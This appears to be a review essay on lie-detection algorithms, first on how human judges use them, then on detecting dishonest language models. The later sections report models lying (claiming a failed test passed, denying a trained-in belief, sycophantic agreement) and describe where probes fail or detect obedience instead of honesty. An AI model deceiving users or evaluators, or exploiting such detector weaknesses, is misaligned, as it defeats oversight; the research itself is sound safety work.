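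Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability. Even judges who knew the detector was 89% accurate rated their own performance slightly above the detector's, at 5.95 on a scale where 5 meant equal. Judges who rated themselves higher also moved further from the detector's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

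The design may have encouraged cautious answers. Judges received a flat £1.80 whether they were right or wrong, and nothing happened to a writer they called a liar. An answer near the middle therefore had no penalty, and it took the least effort because the slider started there. Paying for accuracy may not be enough to change this, since Kleinberg and Verschuere did pay for it and their judges did no better than chance.

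Judges moved further from the weaker detector than from the better one, and the size of this gap appeared to depend on both the detector's confidence and its verdict. That dependence is less certain than the other findings, because it no longer met the study's 1% threshold for significance when Loconte and colleagues restored the 120 excluded participants. Many of these people had misremembered the detector's accuracy, so including them would be expected to weaken an effect that depends on knowing it. The main differences between lie and truth verdicts, and between levels of confidence, remained.

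Experiments on other tasks give little sign that people dislike a confident AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes earlier research in which people performed better when an AI overstated its confidence. This would make sense if people habitually discount the confidence they see, because exaggeration would partly offset the discount. But exaggeration would also make a bad detector more persuasive. The paper reports that a more careful approach, adjusting a calibrated score for the way people misread probabilities, improved people's decisions.

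### Flags before or after watching

The judges in Loconte and colleagues' experiment saw each statement together with its verdict. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) varied which of the two came first. They used clips from the final round of *Golden Balls*, a British television show from 2007 to 2009. Two contestants play for a prize that averages more than £13,000, and each secretly chooses to "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Before choosing, they talk for about 20 seconds and almost always promise to split. In these clips, 46% of contestants then stole.

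The detector, like Kleinberg and Verschuere's, combined many small decision trees. It used measurements of contestants' faces, voices and words, along with their age and gender and the size of the prize. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained it on 302 contestants and tested it on another 128, where it was right 65.6% of the time, with an AUC of 0.71. In a first experiment, 615 people who watched clips without help were right 53.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.53. Learning the contestant's real choice after each guess did not make them better. Age and the size of the prize were among the detector's more useful clues, so it was partly predicting who would be tempted to steal, not just recognising signs of deception.

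In a second experiment, all 597 viewers watched the same 20 clips and estimated the chance that each contestant would steal. They could earn a $5 bonus for a good estimate. Some also received the detector's advice. The detector was more than 70% sure about eight of the clips, and each viewer who received advice saw flags on four of these. Two flags marked contestants as very likely to steal, and two marked them as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were correct, but the researchers did not tell viewers how accurate the detector was. One group saw each flag before the clip. Another watched the clip, thought about a guess, and then saw the flag on the screen where they entered their estimate.

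| | No flags | Flag before clip | Flag after clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "very unlikely" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| AUC, flagged clips | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

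(The first column shows estimates for the same clips without their flags.)

Early flags had a much larger effect. They widened the difference between the two kinds of clip from about 6 percentage points to 38, while late flags widened it to 16. Average accuracy across both kinds rose from 52% to 64% with early flags. It was 55% with late flags, and neither kind of late flag raised accuracy significantly. The early group was also about three points more accurate on clips without flags, even before seeing its first flag, so some of its advantage was probably luck, and the gain from early flags is closer to nine or ten points.

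These viewers were willing to accept a confident accusation. An early "very likely" flag raised their estimate of the chance that the contestant would steal by 21 points, while an early "very unlikely" flag lowered it by 11. The accusations were also less reliable. Across all the test clips on which the detector's confidence was above 70%, it was right 64% of the time when it predicted stealing and 79% of the time when it predicted splitting. Perhaps viewers found it easy to suspect a contestant because stealing is an ordinary move in the game, whereas calling someone's account of a car accident a lie is close to accusing them of fraud.

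### Confirmation bias or something simpler?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it more weight. A viewer who sees the flag first may notice whatever fits it, such as a nervous glance, while one who sees the clip first forms an opinion and then judges the flag against that opinion. A rational viewer would reach the same estimate in either order, because the information is the same.

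Viewers' accounts of their own reasoning fit this explanation. In the early group, 31% said they had trusted the algorithm and another 40% said they had combined its advice with their own view. In the late group, the figures were 13% and 22%, and 40% said they had relied only on their own view. The two groups had similar opinions of the flags' accuracy, so early flags did not work by making the detector seem more accurate. Laziness is also an unlikely explanation, because both groups spent about the same time on each clip.

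But none of this shows that the flag changed what people saw in the clip. The 31% who said they trusted the algorithm may have done what it suggested. Viewers might also have used an early flag as a starting point and adjusted from it too little, without looking for supporting evidence. The late group, like Schemmer and colleagues' judges, may have stuck to the answer they already had.

People's confidence in their first answer may be part of the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence before seeing an AI's answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting one by about 42%. But in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's first experiment, the number of clips people thought they had judged correctly was practically unrelated to the number they really had. A viewer who rejects a flag out of confidence is therefore not especially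 likely to be rejecting a wrong one.

### Better judgment or more compliance?

As with Lai and Tan's judges, viewers may have become more accurate mainly by following the advice more often. The flags were right 75% of the time, while viewers without flags were right about 52% of the time on the same clips.

Suppose that viewers let the flag decide on half of the flagged clips, chosen at random, and used their own judgment on the rest. Their accuracy would be

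0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 52% = 63.5%,

which is almost exactly what the early group achieved. Compliance alone is therefore enough to explain the result. It would also have a cost that the average conceals. If viewers' own accuracy was 52% on all the flagged clips, it would rise to 76% where the flag was right and fall to 26% where it was wrong.

The published accuracy figures combine right and wrong flags, so they can't show whether this happened. Separating them would be a simple test. If accuracy held up on the wrongly flagged clips, early flags would have done more than make people follow them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates its results this way for questions on which an AI was unsure. One kind of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

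Other evidence on timing points more towards compliance. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), clinicians who had to record a provisional answer before seeing an AI's reading of a medical image agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was accurate. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's review of earlier studies raises the same question. They list nine in which people received advice before forming a judgment, and count all nine as showing an effect. In one of them, 79% of participants agreed with a computer system that was wrong. They list four others, including Kleinberg and Verschuere's, in which advice came later and people made little use of it. But the studies differ in much more than timing. Those with later advice include studies of restaurant inspectors and criminal courts, where people may have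 had other reasons to stick to their own decisions.

When advice comes after judges have already answered, they lose much of the benefit of a good detector. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people adopted right advice that contradicted their own answer only 34% of the time, and wrong advice 20% of the time. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but they mostly kept their first answer.

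Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that websites should flag deceptive content as early as possible. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the flags are. If only 40% of flags were right, viewers who relied on early flags for half their judgments would be right on about 46% of flagged clips, compared with 52% without any flags. The late group's results are consistent with viewers relying on flags for about one clip in eight, and at that rate the same inaccurate flags would lower accuracy only to about 50%. A site can't know whether early flags would help or hurt its viewers' accuracy unless it has measured its detector's accuracy on its own videos.

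## Accusations when a lie detector is available

The experiments described so far mostly measured how often judges were right. A person suspected of lying may care more about how often judges call people liars.

A judge can accuse more people without getting any better at telling who is lying. Suppose a judge who can't tell the difference hears 50 liars and 50 honest people. If the judge accuses 20 of them at random, about 10 accusations will be right and 10 wrong. If the judge accuses 60, about 30 will be right and 30 wrong. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but the second time the judge accuses three times as many honest people. Another judge who also accuses 20 people, all of them liars, is 70% accurate. When half the statements are lies, extra accusations raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

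### A verdict for five pence

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how a detector affects accusations. They asked people online to describe something they really intended to do at the weekend. Each person then picked other participants' activities that they had no plans to do themselves, and wrote about one as if it were their own. A false statement could earn its author £2 if a later participant believed it.

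The statements contain few clues to whether they are true. Two of them are about building a computer. The truthful author lists the parts, down to the model of keyboard. The liar mentions needing a more powerful machine for a new side job producing images for architects.

The detector was a version of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,536 of these statements. BERT dates from 2018, so it was already old when the main experiment took place in May 2023. The detector classified 66.86% of the statements correctly. It flagged 81% of the lies, but also 47% of the true statements. Overall, it called 64% of the statements lies when only half were, whereas most people call too few statements lies.

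Each of 2,040 judges then read one statement and decided whether it was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies, and earned 50 pence for a correct answer. They also knew that an accusation would cost the statement's writer money, whether or not the writer had lied. An earlier version of the paper, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), puts this loss at £2. Judges who could see or request the detector's verdict were told that it was "state-of-the-art", but not how accurate it was.

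The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four groups. One group had no detector, and a second always saw the detector's verdict. A third could buy the verdict for five pence. The fourth got the same offer, but anyone who accepted it was told that the verdict was unavailable and got their money back. This "blocked" group shows how people who want a verdict make judgments without one.

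The accusation rates, together with the precision figures that von Schenk and colleagues give in their supplement, allow the right and wrong accusations to be counted:

| Group | Accusation rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19.2% | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Verdict always shown | 30.4% | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
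| Verdict optional | 31.8% | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| (Detector alone) | 63.9% | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

In the optional group, 160 judges bought the verdict. Of the 106 who saw "lie", 90 (84.9%) accused the author, compared with only 3 of the 54 (5.6%) who saw "truth". Judges who always saw the verdict followed it much less often. Of the 326 who saw "lie", 131 (40.2%) accused the author, as did 24 of the 184 (13.0%) who saw "truth".

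### Were the extra accusations right?

Judges who always saw the detector's verdict made 54 more correct accusations than a separate group with no detector, and only three more accusations against honest authors. Wrong accusations made up 39% of their total, compared with 59% in the group with no detector.

The optional group gives more support to the worry. It made 64 more accusations than the group with no detector, 43 of them right and 21 wrong. Someone who considers a false accusation more than twice as bad as a missed lie would prefer that these judges had never been offered the detector. Still, the share of accusations that were wrong fell in this group too, to 49%.

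This experiment gives good support for the claim that detectors lead people to make more accusations, but only weak support for the claim that they lead people to accuse a larger number of honest authors. The increase from 58 to 79 wrong accusations would be narrowly significant at the 5% level. The difference between the 79 in the optional group and the 61 in the group that always saw the verdict would not be significant.

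Luck probably affected both comparisons. Judges with no detector accused more honest authors than liars, which is slightly worse than guessing. If they had made their 98 accusations at random, about 49 would have been right. Estimates for the other groups assume that judges had no ability of their own and that the detector was as accurate as usual on the statements where they followed it. The group that always saw the verdict would then have made about 89 right accusations and 66 wrong ones, and the optional group about 92 and 70.

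By this estimate, the two ways of offering the verdict had nearly the same effect. Both raised the number of wrong accusations by more than a third and the number of right ones by more than 80%. The almost unchanged number of wrong accusations in the group that always saw the verdict is therefore not very reassuring, especially as its margin of error runs from about 16 fewer to 22 more. By the same estimate, the judges seem to have added little themselves, because their 94 right accusations are close to the 89 expected from people who cannot detect lies.

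Most judges did not buy the detector's verdict, which kept the number of wrong accusations down. If all 510 judges had followed it as closely as the buyers did, they would have made about 178 right accusations and 109 wrong ones. That is nearly twice as many wrong accusations as the judges with no detector made.

### When lies are rarer

Half of the statements in the experiment were lies, which made the detector's accusations look better than they would in most real settings. The formula for precision shows what would happen to the same detector over 1,000 statements:

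| Lie base rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 404 | 235 | 63% |
| 10% | 81 | 424 | 16% |
| 5% | 40 | 447 | 8% |

If 5% of statements were lies and judges followed the detector as buyers did, they would make about 35 right accusations and 408 wrong ones. Judges who accused as often as the group with no detector would make about 8 right accusations and 216 wrong ones. Real judges might accuse less often if they knew lies were rare. But to do so they would have to discount the detector's verdicts heavily, and the buyers showed little sign of discounting them.

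False positives are an old problem in lie detection. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), about the border-check lie detector iBorderCtrl, cites a 2003 review of the polygraph by the US National Research Council. The review concluded that even a polygraph that worked as well as its sellers claimed would be no use for screening a population in which few people are lying, because it would produce too many false positives.

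Newer detectors do not necessarily lead to fewer accusations. The Gemini model in Higley's account had a false-alarm rate of 80.5%. If people followed a detector like that as readily as von Schenk's buyers followed theirs, they would accuse about 69% of honest speakers.

Current language models can do much better in some circumstances. In August 2026 the blogger Philosophy bear, in *Lie detection and language models*, tested them on statements by 80 people who had each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. Accuracy reached 94% when the models had enough information. If a detector were right about 94% of lies and 94% of truths, about 64% of its accusations would be correct when 10% of statements were lies, and about 45% when 5% were. Accusations that are right 45% of the time could be a good reason to look for more evidence,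 which is hard to say of accusations that are right 8% of the time.

### Who wants a verdict?

About a third of the judges who could request a verdict did so (31.4% in the optional group and 32.2% in the blocked group). von Schenk and colleagues describe the other two-thirds as showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms even when they would improve decisions. For some of these judges, the price could be a simpler explanation. A correct answer earned 50 pence and the verdict cost five, so buying it made financial sense only for judges who expected it to raise their chance of being right by at least ten percentage points. A judge who expected to be right 60% of the time alone would have needed a detector that was right at least 70% of the time, and this detector was less accurate than that.

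Judges working alone did no better than chance, so an average buyer who always followed the verdict could expect to gain about 17 percentage points in accuracy, worth a little over eight pence. The actual buyers were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 48.8% for people in the blocked group who had asked for the verdict. That gain was worth slightly less than the five pence the verdict cost. The buyers seem to have been unlucky, because with the detector's usual accuracy they would have been right about 63% of the time and made a small profit.

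After the task, judges answered questions about the detector. Those who thought it was better than the average person, or better than themselves, were more likely to have asked for its verdict. A one-standard-deviation rise in these beliefs went with increases of about six and five percentage points, respectively, in the likelihood of asking. Those who thought it often made false accusations were less likely to have asked. This suggests that judges chose partly according to how good they thought the detector was, much as Bhattacharya and colleagues found that judges who expected more from GPT-4 switched to its picks more often. But the judges answered after deciding, and buyers had also seen a verdict, so some answers may be justifications of the choices they had already made.

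Oddly, beliefs about the detector's overall accuracy did not predict whether people asked for its judgment. Von Schenk and colleagues explain that judges who rated the detector highly were convinced they could outperform it. But the correlation in their paper seems to show the reverse. Judges who rated the detector's accuracy highly tended to give higher numbers on a scale where higher meant that the detector was better than the judge.

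### Do people ignore a verdict they didn't ask for?

Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people who would not have asked for the lie detector's verdict ignore it when they are shown it anyway. They could only infer this by comparing groups, because judges in the group that always saw the verdict never had to say whether they wanted it.

Their idea can be tested by predicting how the group that always saw the verdict should have behaved. Suppose that 31.4% of its judges acted like buyers, accusing 84.9% of the time after "lie" and 5.6% after "truth". Suppose the rest ignored the verdict and accused 19.7% of the time, like the judges in the optional group who didn't buy. After a "lie" verdict, the accusation rate should then be

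0.314 × 84.9% + 0.686 × 19.7% = 40.2%.

| Verdict | Predicted accusation rate | Actual accusation rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Lie" | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| "Truth" | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| All | 31.2% | 30.4% |

The predictions fit remarkably well. The separate figures for each verdict are a better test than the overall rate that the journal article relies on, because people who partly followed the verdict would accuse more after "lie" and less after "truth", and the two changes could cancel out in the overall rate.

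However, the fit doesn't prove that the other judges ignored the verdict, partly because the groups were small. The actual rates imply that judges who would not have asked for the verdict made accusations about 20% of the time after "lie" and 16% after "truth". The margin of error is wide enough that the true gap could be about 15 points. So these judges may have taken some notice of the verdict, though far less than the buyers, whose gap was 79 points.

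A more serious problem is that the prediction assumes people follow a verdict equally closely whether or not they have paid for it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that paying may create a psychological commitment to use what one has bought. If the judges who would have bought the verdict accused only 60% of the time after an unrequested "lie", the others must have accused about 31% of the time to produce the same total, so they did not ignore the verdict. In the journal article, von Schenk and colleagues write that the results are possible "only if" the others disregarded the verdict completely, but in the 2023 version they more cautiously call the results "in line with" this interpretation. Asking all judges whether they want the verdict, and then showing it to a random half of those who decline, would show whether those who decline ignore it.

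Buyers accused 58.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for judges who asked for the verdict but were blocked. Since chance decided whose requests were blocked, getting the verdict must account for nearly all of this 30-point difference. Buyers may also be more suspicious people who would have accused somewhat more often anyway. In the blocked group, judges who didn't ask for the verdict accused 20.8% of the time. Von Schenk and colleagues treat this rate and the 28.0% as equal because the difference was not statistically significant, but with a *p*-value of 0.07 it may well be real. Even so, it is much too small to explain the buyers' rate.

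### Does the detector take the blame?

Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a detector makes accusing easier because it lets the accuser hand over some of the responsibility. The argument has four steps:

1. A false accusation harms the accused, and the accuser may have to answer for it.
2. People therefore hold back from accusing others, even when they suspect a lie.
3. Someone who accuses on a detector's advice feels, or is held, less responsible.
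4. A detector therefore leads people to accuse more often than its evidence alone would.

The first step seems right for everyday life, but only half of it applies to the experiment. An accusation cost the author money, but the judges were anonymous and never had to answer to anyone, so any responsibility they felt came from their own conscience.

Conscience could be enough to make a judge hold back. Let *p* be the chance that the statement is a lie, and let *w* be how much the judge values a pound for the author compared with a pound for themselves. Accusing brings the judge an expected £0.50 × *p* but takes £2 from the author, while believing the author brings an expected £0.50 × (1 − *p*). Accusing is therefore the better choice only if

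*p* > 0.5 + 2*w*.

When this detector labelled a statement a lie, *p* was 0.63. Even a judge who fully trusted the detector should have let the author go after a "lie" verdict if they valued a pound for the author at more than about six and a half pence for themselves. A judge can therefore reject an accusation out of generosity to the author rather than distrust of the detector.

But other results suggest that people rarely accuse even when accusing does no harm. Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided judges called only about 23% of written plans lies, though the writers had no bonus to lose. Loconte and colleagues' judges knew of no consequences for the writers and still leaned towards "truthful". Truth-default theory, which both Loconte's and von Schenk's teams draw on, holds that people believe others automatically until something triggers suspicion. If so, judges accuse few people mainly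 because they suspect few, which the second step does not allow for. A "lie" verdict could then trigger suspicion without shifting any blame away from the judge. Von Schenk's judges could only accuse or not accuse, so the experiment can't separate what they believed from what they were willing to say.

The evidence on the third step is mixed. People who said they would feel guiltier about a false accusation were not more likely to buy the verdict, as would be expected if people bought it to spare themselves guilt. Moving from the lowest possible guilt rating to the highest was associated with a fall of about one percentage point in the chance of asking for the verdict, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people asked for it at least partly because they wanted to judge accurately and fairly.

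This is weak evidence against the idea that a wish to share blame increased demand for the detector. People who dread making a false accusation have a reason to want to share the blame, but they can also avoid accusing anybody, in which case they need no detector. These two tendencies could cancel out. The researchers also asked about guilt after the judgment, so if the detector relieved buyers of responsibility, they may have reported less guilt, which would hide the relation between guilt and demand.

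The theory also has difficulty explaining the low accusation rate among judges who always saw the verdict. They too could blame the machine, yet 60% of those who saw "lie" did not accuse the author. The theory could still hold if people feel shielded from blame only when they have deliberately sought advice, as a manager might after consulting a lawyer. But choosing to consult the machine could just as easily make someone feel more responsible for what follows.

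The fourth step has no clear support, because a machine's verdict gives judges evidence as well as an excuse. The verdicts were right more often than the buyers were, which could explain why buyers followed them even if blame played no part. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some judges that the author will learn who made the accusation and others that the author will learn only the machine's verdict. If blame matters, the second group should accuse more often, even though both groups have the same evidence.

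### Why judges resist some accusations and follow others

Von Schenk and colleagues report that judges who always saw the verdict followed it 87.0% of the time when it was "truth" and 40.2% of the time when it was "lie". They conclude that people prefer to follow advice that doesn't require them to accuse anyone. But judges with no detector believed 80.8% of authors anyway, so someone who paid no attention to the verdict would also seem to follow most "truth" verdicts and few "lie" verdicts. A fairer measure is how many people changed their answer because of the verdict:

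| | Accusation rate without a verdict | After "lie" | After "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict always shown | 19.2% | 40.2% | 13.0% |
| Verdict bought | 28.0% | 84.9% | 5.6% |

(The first column uses the group with no detector for the first row, and the blocked judges who had asked for a verdict for the second.)

Among judges who always saw the verdict, "lie" raised the accusation rate by 21 percentage points, while "truth" lowered it by six. Without a verdict, about 81% would have believed the author, so "lie" changed the minds of about 26% of them. "Truth" changed the minds of about 32% of those who would otherwise have accused. For buyers, these shares were 79% and 80%. This assumes that, without a verdict, judges would have accused equally often on statements the detector called lies and on those it called truths, which is plausible for people who can't tell lies from truths.

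On this measure, neither group was much less willing to follow an accusation than a reassurance. The groups differed in how many people took notice of the verdict. The judges in Loconte's study were also less resistant to accusations than they first seemed.

Experiments also differ in how far a "lie" verdict moves judges:

| Experiment | How judges got the verdict | Pay for accuracy? | Response to "lie" |
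|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere | Always shown, with the statement | Yes | Ignored it on average |
| Loconte and colleagues | Always shown, with the statement | No | Kept about half of a good detector's score |
| Von Schenk and colleagues | Always shown | Yes | 26% changed their minds |
| Von Schenk and colleagues | Bought after reading | Yes | 79% changed their minds |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Flag before the clip | Yes | Estimate rose 21 points |
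| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Flag after the clip | Yes | Estimate rose 9 points |

Paying judges for accuracy doesn't explain the differences, since Loconte's judges used their detector more than Kleinberg and Verschuere's did. Harm to the accused doesn't explain them either. Von Schenk's experiment was the only one in which an accusation cost someone money, yet its buyers were the most willing to accuse.

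Timing mattered for the *Golden Balls* clips, but it can't explain why the buyers accepted the advice. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, von Schenk's judges bought their advice after seeing the statement, when people are supposed to resist it. The likely difference is that the buyers asked for advice, probably because they were unsure, whereas people who get an unrequested flag at that point may have already decided.

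Letting judges choose whether to buy a verdict also selects for people who are ready to change their answer. For a judge inclined to believe the author, a verdict is worth five pence only if "lie" would lead them to accuse. So the 84.9% describes only the third of judges who thought a verdict was worth buying, and doesn't show that most people would accuse an author because a detector returned "lie".

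Making the verdict free might weaken this selection. Von Schenk and colleagues expect that more people would then use it but follow it less, though they tested only one price, so this remains a guess. In an additional experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 53% of participants chose to let the algorithm make the prediction for flagged clips, compared with the third who asked for a verdict in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. This gap may have little to do with price, because delegating a guess about a game-show contestant is different from buying advice on whether to accuse someone.

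Later experiments have not settled which of these differences matters most. Loconte and colleagues present their results as a refinement of von Schenk's, arguing that information about a detector's accuracy and confidence can discourage people from blindly following its accusations. Their design can't show this, because every judge received that information. Their judges also could not decline the detector's verdict. Loconte and colleagues recommend adding that option in future work and paying judges for accuracy.

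The way a company offers its detector may therefore affect accusations as much as the detector's quality does. A browser that labels every post would reach many people who take little notice, while a button marked "check for lies" would attract fewer people, most of whom would believe the answer. The button's users would also choose which posts to check. If they mostly checked posts they already found suspicious, lies would be more common among those than among posts in general, and more of the accusations would be right. Von Schenk's judges had no such choice, because each saw a single statement picked at random.

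## What changes when the suspected liar is an AI model

Companies that build language models want to know whether their models' answers are honest. They pay people to rate the answers and use the ratings to train the models, so an evaluator who mistakes a lie for an honest answer may reward lying. A detector might help the evaluator, much as a fake-review detector might help someone booking a hotel. Researchers who study human lies can ask someone to describe a plan they don't have, so they know the description is a lie, but with a model they first have to establish what it believes.

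### What counts as a dishonest answer

A model's answer is dishonest if the model asserts something it internally represents as false, or if it misleads on purpose. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first criterion and calls a statement that meets it a "knowing falsehood", because intentions are even harder to establish than beliefs. The second criterion covers a model that conceals something or chooses true statements that give a false impression. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also counts deliberate concealment as deception.

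A model that gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening because it never learned the right one is mistaken, not lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise distinguishes lying from hallucination, the usual word for a model's made-up facts. A lie can also be true by accident. If a model believes the bridge opened in 1932 and says 1934 to mislead someone, it has lied even if 1934 is correct.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. This approach works well for animals, because observers can guess that a dog wants food and work out from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. It works less well for chatbots, because nobody is sure what a chatbot wants, if anything, and nearly all of its behaviour is talking.

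Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a program reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed. The model may give one answer when nothing is at stake and another under pressure. Or its developers may have trained it on material it could reproduce only if it had learned the fact.

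### Role-play, flattery and trained falsehoods

The definition can be hard to apply to role-play. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are secure after a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described its straight posture and steady voice in the style of a novel. Under the test's rules, this would count as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought it was deceiving anyone. When they told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini.

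A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues suspect that telling Gemini it was Qwen changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a researcher would be wrong to label the claim a lie just because Gemini gives another name in other conversations.

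von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary helpful assistant. A model playing a flat-earther is then lying when it says the Earth is flat. Their reason is safety, since the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it. This seems a sensible rule for a warning system, but it would also make a liar of a model that wrote a villain's lines at the user's request.

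Researchers call flattery by a model sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as lying if it changes its answer to a science question after a user claims expertise and prefers another answer. But a person who changes their answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate may have changed their mind rather than lied.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports evidence for this more innocent explanation in four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models also adopted false claims from sources other than the user, and did so more often when the source seemed reliable. They followed the user's false claim about equally often whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, although a flatterer would have little reason to agree in private. However, the researchers told the models in both cases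 that only correctness would count, which may have discouraged flattery.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined the internal components of twelve openly available models and reached the opposite conclusion, that these models register a user's error and agree anyway. The same few components responded to a false statement on its own and to a user's false belief. Switching them off in a small Google model raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging facts.

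Both findings could be right. A student may feel that a professor's claim is wrong and still decide that the professor probably knows better. Pandey's signal shows that a claim conflicts with something the model has learned, but not what the model concludes after taking the user's word into account. Sycophancy is clearly a lie only if the model still represents its final answer as false after hearing the user's claim.

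Training can also make a model say false things without making it a liar. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model that developers train to say the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes the sky is blue. But it may have come to believe the sky is green, or it may say so by reflex, as an opossum plays dead.

One way to test whether a model holds a belief it denies is to see whether it acts on that belief elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute trained models to treat the user as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb has to agree with the speaker's gender. One model used the feminine form, although it denied knowing the user's gender when they asked directly. The better of two versions acted on the hidden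 belief in 78% of new situations.

Models developed in China provide a more natural case, because they often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. The same model sometimes answers the same question truthfully, and Hollinsworth and colleagues could separate the false answers from the truthful ones almost perfectly using the models' internal states. This suggests that the models often represent the official version as false, and so are not simply repeating errors they learned in training.

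### What a detector can read

The simplest detector is a second language model that reads the suspected model's answer, or a record of its actions if it was running programs. This detector works on any model, but it has only the information a human reader would have, which can be too little. In work by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models deny having a particular hidden goal. The denial is true for one and a lie for the other, so the answer alone cannot distinguish them.

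A second model can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which sometimes contains an admission of deception. In Cooney's example, the model wrote that it knew the user was female and should deny it. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Smith and colleagues warn that more capable models may plan a lie without writing it down.

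The third approach is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers record activations from honest and dishonest answers and train the probe to separate them, much as Ott and colleagues did with word counts. Many probes work better when researchers add a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the reply themselves, and read the activations at that point. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use one on most commercial models.

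### Results from 2025 and 2026

An influential early result was too optimistic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a problem in the code that set the cut-off, and got a hit rate of 73.2%.

Liars' Bench, a collection of several kinds of lie that Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, was harder. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance on much of it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, July 2026) tested six types of probe on four of its parts, using a Mistral model. Probes trained on other lies had average AUCs between 0.41 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, most scored below 0.2, meaning they usually rated the honest answer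 as more deceptive than the lie.

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, so the activations contained something that separated lies from truths. But probes trained on one kind of lie did not detect that signal in another. Some of the signal may also have had little to do with lying, just as a classifier could learn which website the hotel reviews came from.

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a model told on instruction with lies that they had trained into it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of honest answers called honest, for which guessing scores 0.5:

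| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer's activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Second model that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the researchers selected cases. They kept only those where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning. More encouragingly, when they tested 31 models that were instructed to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models.

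Some probes seem to have learned to detect obedience instead of honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On tests like this, nearly every earlier probe usually rated the false answer as more honest when it followed the instruction and the true one didn't. The one exception gave reversed scores on other tests. Honesty and obedience had mostly gone together in these probes' training data. A new probe, trained partly on examples where they conflicted, made no mistakes on this test and did best on role-play.

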